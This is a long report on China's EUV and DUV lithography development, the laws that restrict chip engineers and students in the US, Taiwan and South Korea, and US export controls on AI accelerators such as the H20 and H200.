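The project gets some of its parts from old ASML machines and second-hand dealers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. Reuters' sources said it also uses export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

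The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei keeps its teams apart to keep the project secret. This may slow them down, because a blurred pattern could come from the light source, the mirrors or a vibrating stage, and engineers who cannot talk to each other will struggle to find the cause.

The weakest part is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to get anything comparable to Zeiss's mirrors. Hiring from ASML helps less here, since much of the knowledge of how to make them is at Zeiss. Huawei has also hired optics experts for its research institutes in Germany, a source told Nikkei Asia.

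The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Little new information about the prototype has come out since December 2025. In July 2026, Reuters still described it as years from production (Potkin, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reported in August that the prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) describes it as only a light source, but Reuters' account suggests something more complete, because the team had connected the source to an optical system. Reuters' sources gave no details of the mask or wafer stages. Huawei and the Chinese government did not answer Reuters' questions, so the evidence for the prototype still comes mostly from anonymous sources.

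### Light sources from institutes and universities

Lin Nan is the best-known former ASML employee in China's EUV research. Lin worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021 and was head of light source technology. Lin then led a group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

Lin's group uses a solid-state laser, which produces its light in a crystal or glass, instead of ASML's carbon dioxide laser. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that it turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the level needed for commercial use at about 5.5 per cent. To produce 600 watts, the laser would need at least

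$$\frac{600}{0.0342} \approx 17{,}500 \text{ watts}$$

compared with 10,900 watts at 5.5 per cent. Real machines need more because the first mirror does not catch all the light.

The lower efficiency may be acceptable, because solid-state lasers are usually smaller and waste less electricity than carbon dioxide lasers. It may also be possible to raise the efficiency. Hemminga and Versolato's simulations suggest that the conversion works best with laser light of about 4 micrometres, between the wavelengths of common solid-state lasers (about 1 micrometre) and carbon dioxide lasers (10.6 micrometres).

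But at this efficiency, a laser firing ten one-joule pulses a second would produce only a third of a watt of EUV light. Lin's group still needs a laser that is thousands of times as powerful and can run all day.

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, another part of the academy, works on mirrors and lenses. According to one of Reuters' sources, it found a way to feed EUV light into the Shenzhen prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational. The optics still need a lot of refinement. In March 2025 the institute advertised "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan for lithography researchers with doctorates.

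At Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's group uses a laser to vaporise a little tin, then heats the vapour into a plasma with a strong electric current. This design is simpler than ASML's because the laser only has to vaporise the tin, but the electrodes sit close to the plasma, so they heat up and wear out.

TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes the Chinese discharge source as a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. Only one EUV machine with such a source has ever shipped, to imec in 2011. Tom's Hardware puts the Harbin group's output at around 100 watts, a sixth of ASML's. The source may have improved, or the two figures may measure different things.

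An EUV light source that reaches 100 watts in a laboratory can still be far from a product. The Japanese company Gigaphoton announced in 2010 that a laser-driven source had reached 104 watts, and planned to ship a production version in 2011, according to *104 W EUV Light Source Output Achieved* (2010). But ASML became the only company to sell EUV machines for chip production, and it used sources from Gigaphoton's rival Cymer.

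Tsinghua University has the more radical idea of making the light with a particle accelerator. In a storage ring, magnets keep electrons moving in a loop, and the electrons give off light as they turn. They usually travel in bunches a few millimetres long, so their light waves are out of step. If a bunch is much shorter than the wavelength, the waves add up. A thousand electrons then give off a million times as much light as one, instead of a thousand times.

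Producing EUV light requires bunches only nanometres long. *Theoretical and Experimental Studies on Steady-state Microbunching* (2022) describes these as six orders of magnitude shorter than the bunches in conventional rings. In 2021 a team led by Tsinghua researchers demonstrated the basic mechanism at a ring in Berlin, using a laser with a wavelength nearly 80 times that of EUV light.

*Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling* (2024) suggests that such a ring could deliver about a kilowatt, more than ASML's current sources. It would also avoid tin debris. But the ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, so a chipmaker would have to plan its factory around an accelerator. Tom's Hardware describes the idea as an academic project.

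### 15 watts against 600

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, came out of Tsinghua's gas discharge plasma laboratory in 2024. In October 2026 it showed a prototype EUV light source that uses lasers and tin, as ASML's do. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it produces just over 15 watts and that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese. The company expects to bring it to market in three to five years.

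ASML's figures make it possible to estimate how fast a machine with this source would be. A machine needs about 16 seconds per wafer at 600 watts and should need about 11 at 1,000 watts. If part of that time is fixed and the rest depends on the power $P$ in watts, the time per wafer in seconds is roughly

$$t = 2.7 + \frac{8{,}200}{P}$$

The table applies this formula to the two Chinese sources, assuming that the rest of the machine is as good as ASML's.

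| Source | Power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | 15 W | 7 (estimate) |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 100 W | 43 (estimate) |
| ASML, current | 600 W | 220 |
| ASML, planned before 2030 | 1,000 W | 330 |

Seven wafers an hour would be far too slow for a commercial factory but useful for research. ASML's prototype source delivered one watt in 2010 and took about seven years to reach 250 watts. Langdao Silex will also have to show that its source runs reliably. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names both power and long-term stability as major challenges. Other suppliers would have to provide the mirrors and stages.

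In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) asked two Korean professors why China publicises such early results. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks one aim may be to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract money.

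CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* makes a similar argument about an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou. Such machines draw very fine patterns without a mask, but they work point by point, which is far too slow for mass production. Even so, Chinese media presented the machine as a way around export controls. Langdao Silex has been more candid, since it published a power figure that can be compared with ASML's.

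### Chinese DUV machines

China is progressing faster on immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC already uses to make AI chips. In July 2026 Potkin identified the main producer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in capital. It took in teams from SMEE, a Shanghai company that has worked on lithography for more than 20 years, and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

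Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the around 130 immersion machines ASML deploys in a typical year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. In September, the Financial Times gave a higher target of 12 machines by the end of the year and named Yuliangsheng as the producer, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The two reports may well describe the same effort, because Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

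The machines can print the features of a 28-nanometre process in one exposure. SMIC has been testing one from Yuliangsheng since September 2025. The Financial Times compared that machine's design to a 2008 ASML model, and the bank UBS puts Chinese lithography at roughly ASML's 2004 level, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*.

Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly contain projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry sources said such lenses might be available second-hand in China. If Yuliangsheng relies on used lenses, its production would depend on how many it can find. Taking a lens from a working ASML machine might teach the engineers a lot but would not add to China's manufacturing capacity.

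Other important parts come from Japan, and delays at suppliers have slowed production, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). Huawei is trying to reduce this dependence by investing in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and RSLaser, which makes light sources. It also persuades factories to test the new machines. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Bernstein analyst compares Huawei's role to a project manager's.

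Five machines a year may sound trivial, but AI chips do not need many. Even at a poor yield, a million Ascend 950s would take about 69,000 wafers. Suppose each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, and a machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and works 60 per cent of the time. The factory would then need

$$\frac{69{,}000 \times 40}{100 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.6} \approx 5.3$$

machines.

Accuracy is the harder part. One measure is overlay, the error in aligning one layer with another. ASML's best immersion machine has an overlay of 2.5 nanometres and processes 330 wafers an hour, while Aishengna has published neither figure. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a simpler DUV machine with an overlay of 15 nanometres. That would be too inaccurate for cutting wires at a 40-nanometre pitch, which allows an error of about 10 nanometres.

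SMEE's history is another reason for caution. It announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, but no factory had put it into use by August 2026. An executive told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year.

Chinese toolmakers now have better access to factories than SMEE had for most of its history. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. In 2025 the domestic share was over 40 per cent for etching and film deposition but only 18 per cent for lithography, and those lithography machines were mostly for older chips and packaging. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers give domestic toolmakers the settings they use on leading foreign machines. SMIC and CXMT have lost a significant number of chips to faults in domestic equipment, but they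 keep testing it. The toolmakers learn from these failures, and export controls give the chipmakers a reason to tolerate them.

### How long will it take?

The forecasts range from 2028 to the late 2030s, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
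| Langdao Silex | EUV source on the market | 2029–31 |
| AI Futures Project | Immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale | Mid-2030s |
| Experts cited by Jo | Viable EUV machine | Doubtful before 2036 |
| Tom's Hardware headline, July 2026 | Viable DUV machine for 7-nanometre chips | By 2038 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its estimate in June 2026. News of the Aishengna machines a month later did not disprove it, because five machines under test are not commercial-scale production, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) suggested that the forecast had aged badly. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and SMIC makes good wafers with them, the mid-2030s will start to look too late. The 2038 date in the headline of James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, would then be even harder to defend.

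ASML took 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019, which supports the sceptics. The same interval would put Chinese EUV chips in 2043, but China should be faster because its engineers know which approach worked and some of them helped ASML develop it. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML employee, told Reuters that the project is technically feasible and only the timing is in doubt.

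American Affairs is more optimistic and expects Chinese chipmaking equipment to dramatically affect the world's IT industry by 2030. This is more plausible for etching and film deposition, where Chinese companies already sell many machines, than for lithography.

The Shenzhen prototype might produce a few working chips by 2030. Making AI chips in large numbers would take longer, because the light source would have to be far more powerful, the mirrors would have to improve, and SMIC would need several years to develop a process for the new machine. TSMC received early EUV machines about a decade before it used the technology in mass production.

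Chinese chipmakers may also accept a machine that no other company would buy. Didier Scemama, an analyst at BofA Global Research, told Nikkei Asia that China's machines are highly unlikely to be competitive with ASML's but could be good enough for China. The DUV machines are likely to matter more than the EUV prototype for AI chips made before 2030. SMIC depends on ASML machines that need spare parts and regular servicing. If Western governments cut off the parts and servicing, even slow Chinese machines could keep some of SMIC's production lines running.

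## Laws that restrict chip engineers and universities

Engineers can take know-how across a border without shipping anything, as former ASML employees did when they joined the lithography project in Shenzhen. The United States therefore restricts what its citizens and residents may do for advanced Chinese chip factories. It also limits what American companies may show their foreign employees, which Chinese universities can buy controlled American goods, and which Chinese students get visas. Taiwan and South Korea rely more on raids and criminal trials.

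### The US-persons rule

The United States restricted its citizens' work on foreign nuclear, chemical and biological weapons long before it restricted their work on chips. In January 2021 it added work for foreign military intelligence services, according to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). In October 2022 BIS used the same powers to issue a rule requiring a licence for some activities that support advanced chipmaking in China, on the grounds that they could contribute to weapons programmes (BIS 2022). This part of the rule took effect on 12 October.

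BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explain that the term "US person" covers US citizens, permanent residents, refugees with protected status, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone who is in the United States. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in California is therefore a US person until they move back to Shanghai, while an American citizen who moves to Shanghai is still one.

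The rule covers items that the older export controls do not, such as a machine built in China from Chinese parts. Those controls mostly apply to goods and technology with some American connection. A US person needs a licence to authorise the shipment of such an item to an advanced Chinese chip factory, deliver it there, or install, maintain or repair it. In October 2022, a factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

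An American engineer working for the toolmaker Naura in Beijing would need a licence to repair a Naura etching machine on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, but not to repair the same model in a factory that only makes 90-nanometre chips.

The current text, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, allows clerical work without a licence. It doesn't cover published information, fundamental research, or packaging and testing that leave the chip's technology level unchanged. It also exempts people who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the business. The rule therefore mainly restricts Americans employed by Chinese companies.

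The rule is less clear about chip design. BIS's guidance exempts development work that is not directly tied to supplying or servicing particular items for an advanced factory, so under this rule an American chip architect could keep working at a Chinese design company. An executive who approved sending the finished layout to SMIC's 7-nanometre factory might well need a licence. The rule is much narrower than Simon's statement to the congressional commission that the United States had prevented Americans from working for Chinese entities that make or research advanced chips.

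BIS generally presumes it will refuse a licence for work that helps a Chinese-owned factory. If an uncontrolled product could do the same job, BIS decides case by case. The rule has changed little recently, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list it among the main changes BIS made in November.

### Withdrawn staff and changed passports

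Companies reacted within days, before BIS had published its guidance. ASML told its employees in the United States to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China until further notice. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as Americans, according to eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*.

Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. Dozens of American toolmakers' employees worked at YMTC's factory. Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support* reported that the suppliers also stopped supporting installed machines and paused new installations. These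 engineers have seen the same faults in many customers' factories, so a chipmaker that loses them has less information for finding the cause of each breakdown.

It is hard to say how much their departure alone hurt YMTC, because the same rules also restricted sales of new machines, and the United States put YMTC on the Entity List two months later.

The Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American employees to stop working on research projects immediately, according to *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022). Gordon cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that the US rule could affect hundreds of executives and specialists with US citizenship, including company founders.

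Naura's rival AMEC was especially exposed because its founder, Gerald Yin, was a US citizen who had held senior research posts at Lam Research and Applied Materials. AMEC said it was operating as normal (South China Morning Post, *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is 'operating as normal'*). Two other Americans, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later gave up their status as "core technical personnel", reducing that group from nine people to seven. AMEC cited personal reasons, and both remained employees (Shen, *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*).

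Yin became a Chinese citizen again. Zhang (2025) reports that AMEC disclosed the change in its annual report in April 2025 without giving a reason. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) adds that Yin, who was 82, planned to sell a small part of his stake to pay the resulting taxes.

AMEC's revenue rose from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024. The rule may have slowed some of its research, but the wider controls pushed Chinese chipmakers to buy from AMEC instead of its American rivals.

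### Deemed exports

If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads the controlled specifications of an etching machine in California, or hears them explained in conversation, US export rules treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company may need a licence before it shares the specifications with the engineer. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

The October 2022 controls largely spared Chinese employees this requirement. According to BIS's guidance, the new restrictions on chip technology did not apply to deemed exports, except those involving citizens of Iran, North Korea and Syria. Older controls on some chip technology still applied to Chinese citizens, but American companies could keep employing many of their Chinese engineers, who would have been hard to replace, without applying for new licences.

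BIS also lets foreign employees keep their knowledge of a technology they lawfully received before the government controlled it. They need new permission only to receive different controlled technology.

If that engineer later joins a Chinese company, the law still forbids passing on controlled details without a licence, but the United States can do little to enforce this in China. Writing a rule about general skill, such as knowing which machine to check first when the yield drops, is even harder.

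### Listed universities and student visas

The Entity List includes many Chinese universities and research institutes. The United States added the National University of Defense Technology in 2015 and, in 2020, Harbin Institute of Technology, whose researchers are developing an EUV light source. In December 2022 it added Cambricon and ICT, where Cambricon's founders did their research.

In June 2020, soon after their university's listing, students and staff in Harbin lost access to MATLAB, a program engineers worldwide use for calculations and simulations. This was inconvenient, but they could switch to free alternatives, whereas a specialised American measuring instrument would have been harder to replace.

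Listed institutions can still read foreign papers and publish their own, because US export rules do not cover published research. A listing therefore does little to restrict architecture research like DianNao, but it matters more to a laboratory that makes devices.

In 2018 the United States began to limit some visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, such as robotics and advanced manufacturing, to one year. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research also serves the armed forces. The ban exempted undergraduates. By September 2020, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas.

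Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the Chinese students who would otherwise start graduate courses in science and engineering. The proclamation can exclude people because of the university they attended, whatever they plan to study. The Biden administration kept the policy.

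In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had links to the Communist Party or studied in critical fields. Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, Trump said Chinese students were welcome. Such reversals may well deter students choosing a five-year doctoral programme, even those who would have got a visa.

### Suspicion of ethnic Chinese scientists

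In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to investigate the transfer of trade secrets and advanced technology to China. It also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review examined the cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. In January 2021 prosecutors accused him of hiding links to China, including in an application for a research grant. They dropped the case a year later. Chen said the programme had brought "unwarranted fear" to academics. Five months after prosecutors dropped the charges, he helped show that a material called cubic boron arsenide conducts heat and electric charge unusually well. MIT suggested it might be the best semiconductor material ever found.

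The Biden administration ended the initiative in February 2022 because it was seen as unfair to people of Chinese origin. By then, some scientists had left. Gordon reports that more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up their US affiliations in 2021, 22 per cent more than in 2020. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably contributed, so it is unclear how many left because of the prosecutions. But in a survey of about 1,300 US academics of Chinese descent in 2021 and 2022, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

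The US-persons rule depends on citizenship and residence, not ancestry. But it affected Chinese-Americans far more than others, because many of the Americans with senior jobs at Chinese chip companies were born in China. It made no exception for people who had worked openly in China's chip industry for decades.

Unfair suspicion can also defeat the purpose of the restrictions, because an experienced chip engineer who leaves the United States over it may take a job in China.

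### Taiwan's raids on recruiters

Taiwan's government concentrates on the companies that recruit engineers. Chinese companies need its permission to do business in Taiwan, and it generally refuses permission for advanced chip work, so some companies hide who owns them. In late 2020 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, part of the justice ministry, formed a task force to look for these companies, and it had investigated more than 100 cases by March 2025.

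That month the bureau announced an investigation of 11 Chinese companies. Its agents had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. The bureau accused SMIC of using a company in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that looked like an ordinary foreign investment, and of recruiting engineers through it.

Running an unauthorised Chinese business in Taiwan can bring up to three years in prison. In 2022 the legislature added a penalty of up to 12 years for passing core technologies abroad. Prosecutors first used this law in a case about chip secrets in August 2025, but the case involved a former employee of the Japanese chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, not a Chinese company.

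Raids can stop secret recruiters before anyone takes a document, but they do little to stop engineers from moving to China openly. Liang Mong-song and many other TSMC veterans had joined SMIC long before the task force existed.

### Samsung's process recipe

South Korea has prosecuted more of the engineers themselves. Its largest chip case concerns CXMT, the company that China hopes will supply high-bandwidth memory for its AI accelerators. Prosecutors say former Samsung employees gave CXMT the recipe for Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process and in 2016 became the first company to make 18-nanometre DRAM.

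The recipe lists about 600 manufacturing steps, with the machines and settings for each. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that investigators found an engineer named Park had copied information about the process by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, before leaving Samsung. CXMT's first recipe was incomplete. After Park joined, the company quickly finished a recipe of 615 steps and barely changed the order of the steps afterwards.

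The notes covered 615 steps in twelve pages, or about 50 steps a page, so Park could have written only a line or so about each. They were probably most useful to somebody who already knew the process and could fill in the rest.

CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their previous salaries after tax. Some joined in the name of a fertiliser company, and CXMT's managers used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung.

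Investigators discovered the leak in 2022 while looking into another case. They found photographs of the recipe in a presentation file on a server. Park is now a fugitive in China, and Interpol has issued a red notice. South Korea charged ten other people in 2025, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026).

One of the ten, Jeon, had worked at Samsung for 28 years, where he estimated how much its factories would have to spend on equipment. He denied the charges throughout his first trial and was sentenced to seven years in prison in April 2026. The court said he had harmed both Samsung and the country, but gave him some credit because it doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets.

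Jeon confessed on appeal in September. He told the court he was "100 per cent" certain that the recipe came from Samsung, because CXMT had ordered 1.5 trillion won's worth of machines at once in 2018. He argued that a company would not take such a risk unless it knew that the process worked. This is an inference, and he may have confessed in the hope of a shorter sentence. The notebook and photographs are stronger evidence. Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anybody had taken the recipe illegally, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. Another former Samsung researcher testified in August that CXMT's top managers had wanted to obtain the recipe, according to *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지* (권, 2026).

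The table compares this case with two smaller ones. DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports the first-trial sentence of Kim, who led CXMT's first development team. The other two cases come from Wang's *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (2026) and Edaily's *승진 탈락하자…반도체 기술·인력 중국에 넘긴 연구원, 2심도 실형* (2026).

| Defendant | Technology | Outcome |
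|---|---|---|
| Jeon, formerly of Samsung | 18-nanometre DRAM | Seven years in April 2026; confessed during his appeal |
| Kim, formerly of Samsung | 18-nanometre DRAM | Seven years, reduced to six on appeal; Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
| Yang and two colleagues at CXMT | 18-nanometre DRAM | Charged in October 2025 |
| Former SK Hynix employee who sought work at HiSilicon and elsewhere | Image sensors | 18 months, upheld on appeal |
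| Former researchers at a Korean company | Wafer polishing | Prison terms, upheld on appeal in June 2026 |

The Supreme Court found that the lower court should have judged separately whether Kim had acquired the secrets, used them and passed them on to others, but it did not acquit him.

Prosecutors say the members of Yang's group each earned 1.5 to 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times their Samsung salaries. Kim's fine was 200 million won, or 7 to 13 per cent of that amount. Edaily argues that South Korea has to reduce the profit people can expect from leaking technology. In July 2025 the country raised the maximum fine for leaking its most important technologies abroad from 1.5 to 6.5 billion won, enough to take away everything each member of the group allegedly earned.

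### Does restricting people slow China down?

CXMT's history is good evidence that experienced engineers speed up learning in a factory. But even with the recipe and a group of Samsung veterans, CXMT did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, seven years after Samsung. Its engineers still had to make the process work with their own machines.

The US rule could not have stopped this transfer, because the engineers were Korean. It also does not cover Taiwanese, Japanese and European specialists unless they have American citizenship or residence. The restrictions are more likely to raise the price of foreign expertise than to cut it off. Edaily reported in November 2026 that Chinese chip companies were still recruiting foreign engineers aggressively.

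Simon believes that losing Americans greatly increased China's need for experienced staff. That seems right in the short term, when a factory has to keep unfamiliar machines running. But over several years, the Chinese engineers who take over can learn the work, and the US government cannot recall them.

The best figures on home-trained and returning researchers cover people who develop AI models, not chip engineers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution and Stanford University published a study of the 356 people who wrote seven DeepSeek papers. Career histories were available for 271 of them, and 145 of these, or 53.5 per cent, had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Because the histories of the other 85 are unknown, the true share could be between 41 and 65 per cent.

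Foreign experience may have been more important to DeepSeek's core group. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their entire recorded careers in China. Across the whole group, 70.3 per cent of those who moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 who spent at least five years in the United States also returned to China. The length of their stay did not predict who went back, though 13 people are too few to show much of a pattern.

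Zegart and Johnston (2025) had studied a smaller group the year before in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. The Hoover Institution concluded from this work that visa restrictions could backfire by encouraging China to train more of its own researchers while reducing American influence. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that the new study similarly concluded that visa limits and export controls cannot close the talent gap by themselves.

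A Stanford report from April 2026 found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, although more still arrived than left, according to Fortune (2026).

These findings apply better to chip designers, who like AI researchers can learn a lot from published work, than to process engineers, who need a production line to learn. Restricting experienced factory staff is therefore more likely to delay China than keeping out students, who might otherwise have stayed in the United States after their degrees.

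## US controls on AI chips and the demand for Chinese ones

The United States has restricted sales of AI accelerators to China since October 2022. Since 19 November 2026 it has also limited how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent in other countries. A company that cannot get Nvidia's chips has more reason to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, so critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls help China's chipmakers. The controls have probably helped the chipmakers' sales, but they have done less for output, which depends on SMIC's factories and on high-bandwidth memory.

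### How the United States scores a chip

The October 2022 controls applied to chips with both a computing score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Biren's BR100 exceeded the transfer limit. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that this limit included chips that could be programmed to reach 600, so slowing a chip's transfer rate in software did not exempt it.

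The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) calls the computing score total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 780 trillion:

$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992 \qquad\qquad 780 \times 16 = 12{,}480$$

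Accelerators usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the choice of bit length often makes no difference to a chip's score. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 624 by 8 also gives 4,992. If a chip has several scores, the highest counts. BIS ignores the faster speeds that companies advertise for matrices with many zeros.

Nvidia could still legally sell its A800 chip to China because the chip's transfer rate, 400 gigabytes per second, was below the US export limit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer-rate test in October 2023 because chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI models, Export Compliance Daily reported.

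BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Without it, Nvidia could have split the H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,956, below the limit, and customers could have connected the four. But each smaller chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would be the same as the H100's, about 19.

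The table shows the 2023 limits for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | A licence, or advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | A licence, or advance notice to BIS |

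Here is how some well-known chips score. The areas of the Ascend chips are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Logic die area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,480 | 1,330 mm² | 9.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 800 mm² | 10.0 |

These limits cannot stop Huawei from selling a chip that SMIC makes in China, but they do affect where Chinese companies can have their chips made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Chinese company that designs such a chip with American software also needs a US licence to send the design to a factory abroad.

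### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the 2023 limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 2,368, and the threshold was 2,400. At that score, its performance density (TPP divided by die area) had to stay below 3.2, so the die had to be larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2). Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's and disabled much of its computing power.

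The limits did not cover memory, however. The H20 could read 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35. It had 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but could generate text for a single user up to 19 per cent faster.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government.

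The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice in January. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 limit. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below the new limit, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not.

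The seller has to meet several conditions:

- It may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must prevent unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China and several other countries.

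The new policy covered only exports from the United States to customers in China and Macau. BIS still presumed it would refuse a licence for a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore, possibly because American officials considered data centres outside China harder to supervise.

A hundred thousand H200s have as much computing power as 127,000 Ascend 910Cs or 198,000 Ascend 950s. So even fairly small sales of H200s would matter in China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in six months.

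### Beijing discourages Nvidia purchases

By the time the United States allowed H20 sales again, the Chinese government was less keen on them. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. In August, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

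The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

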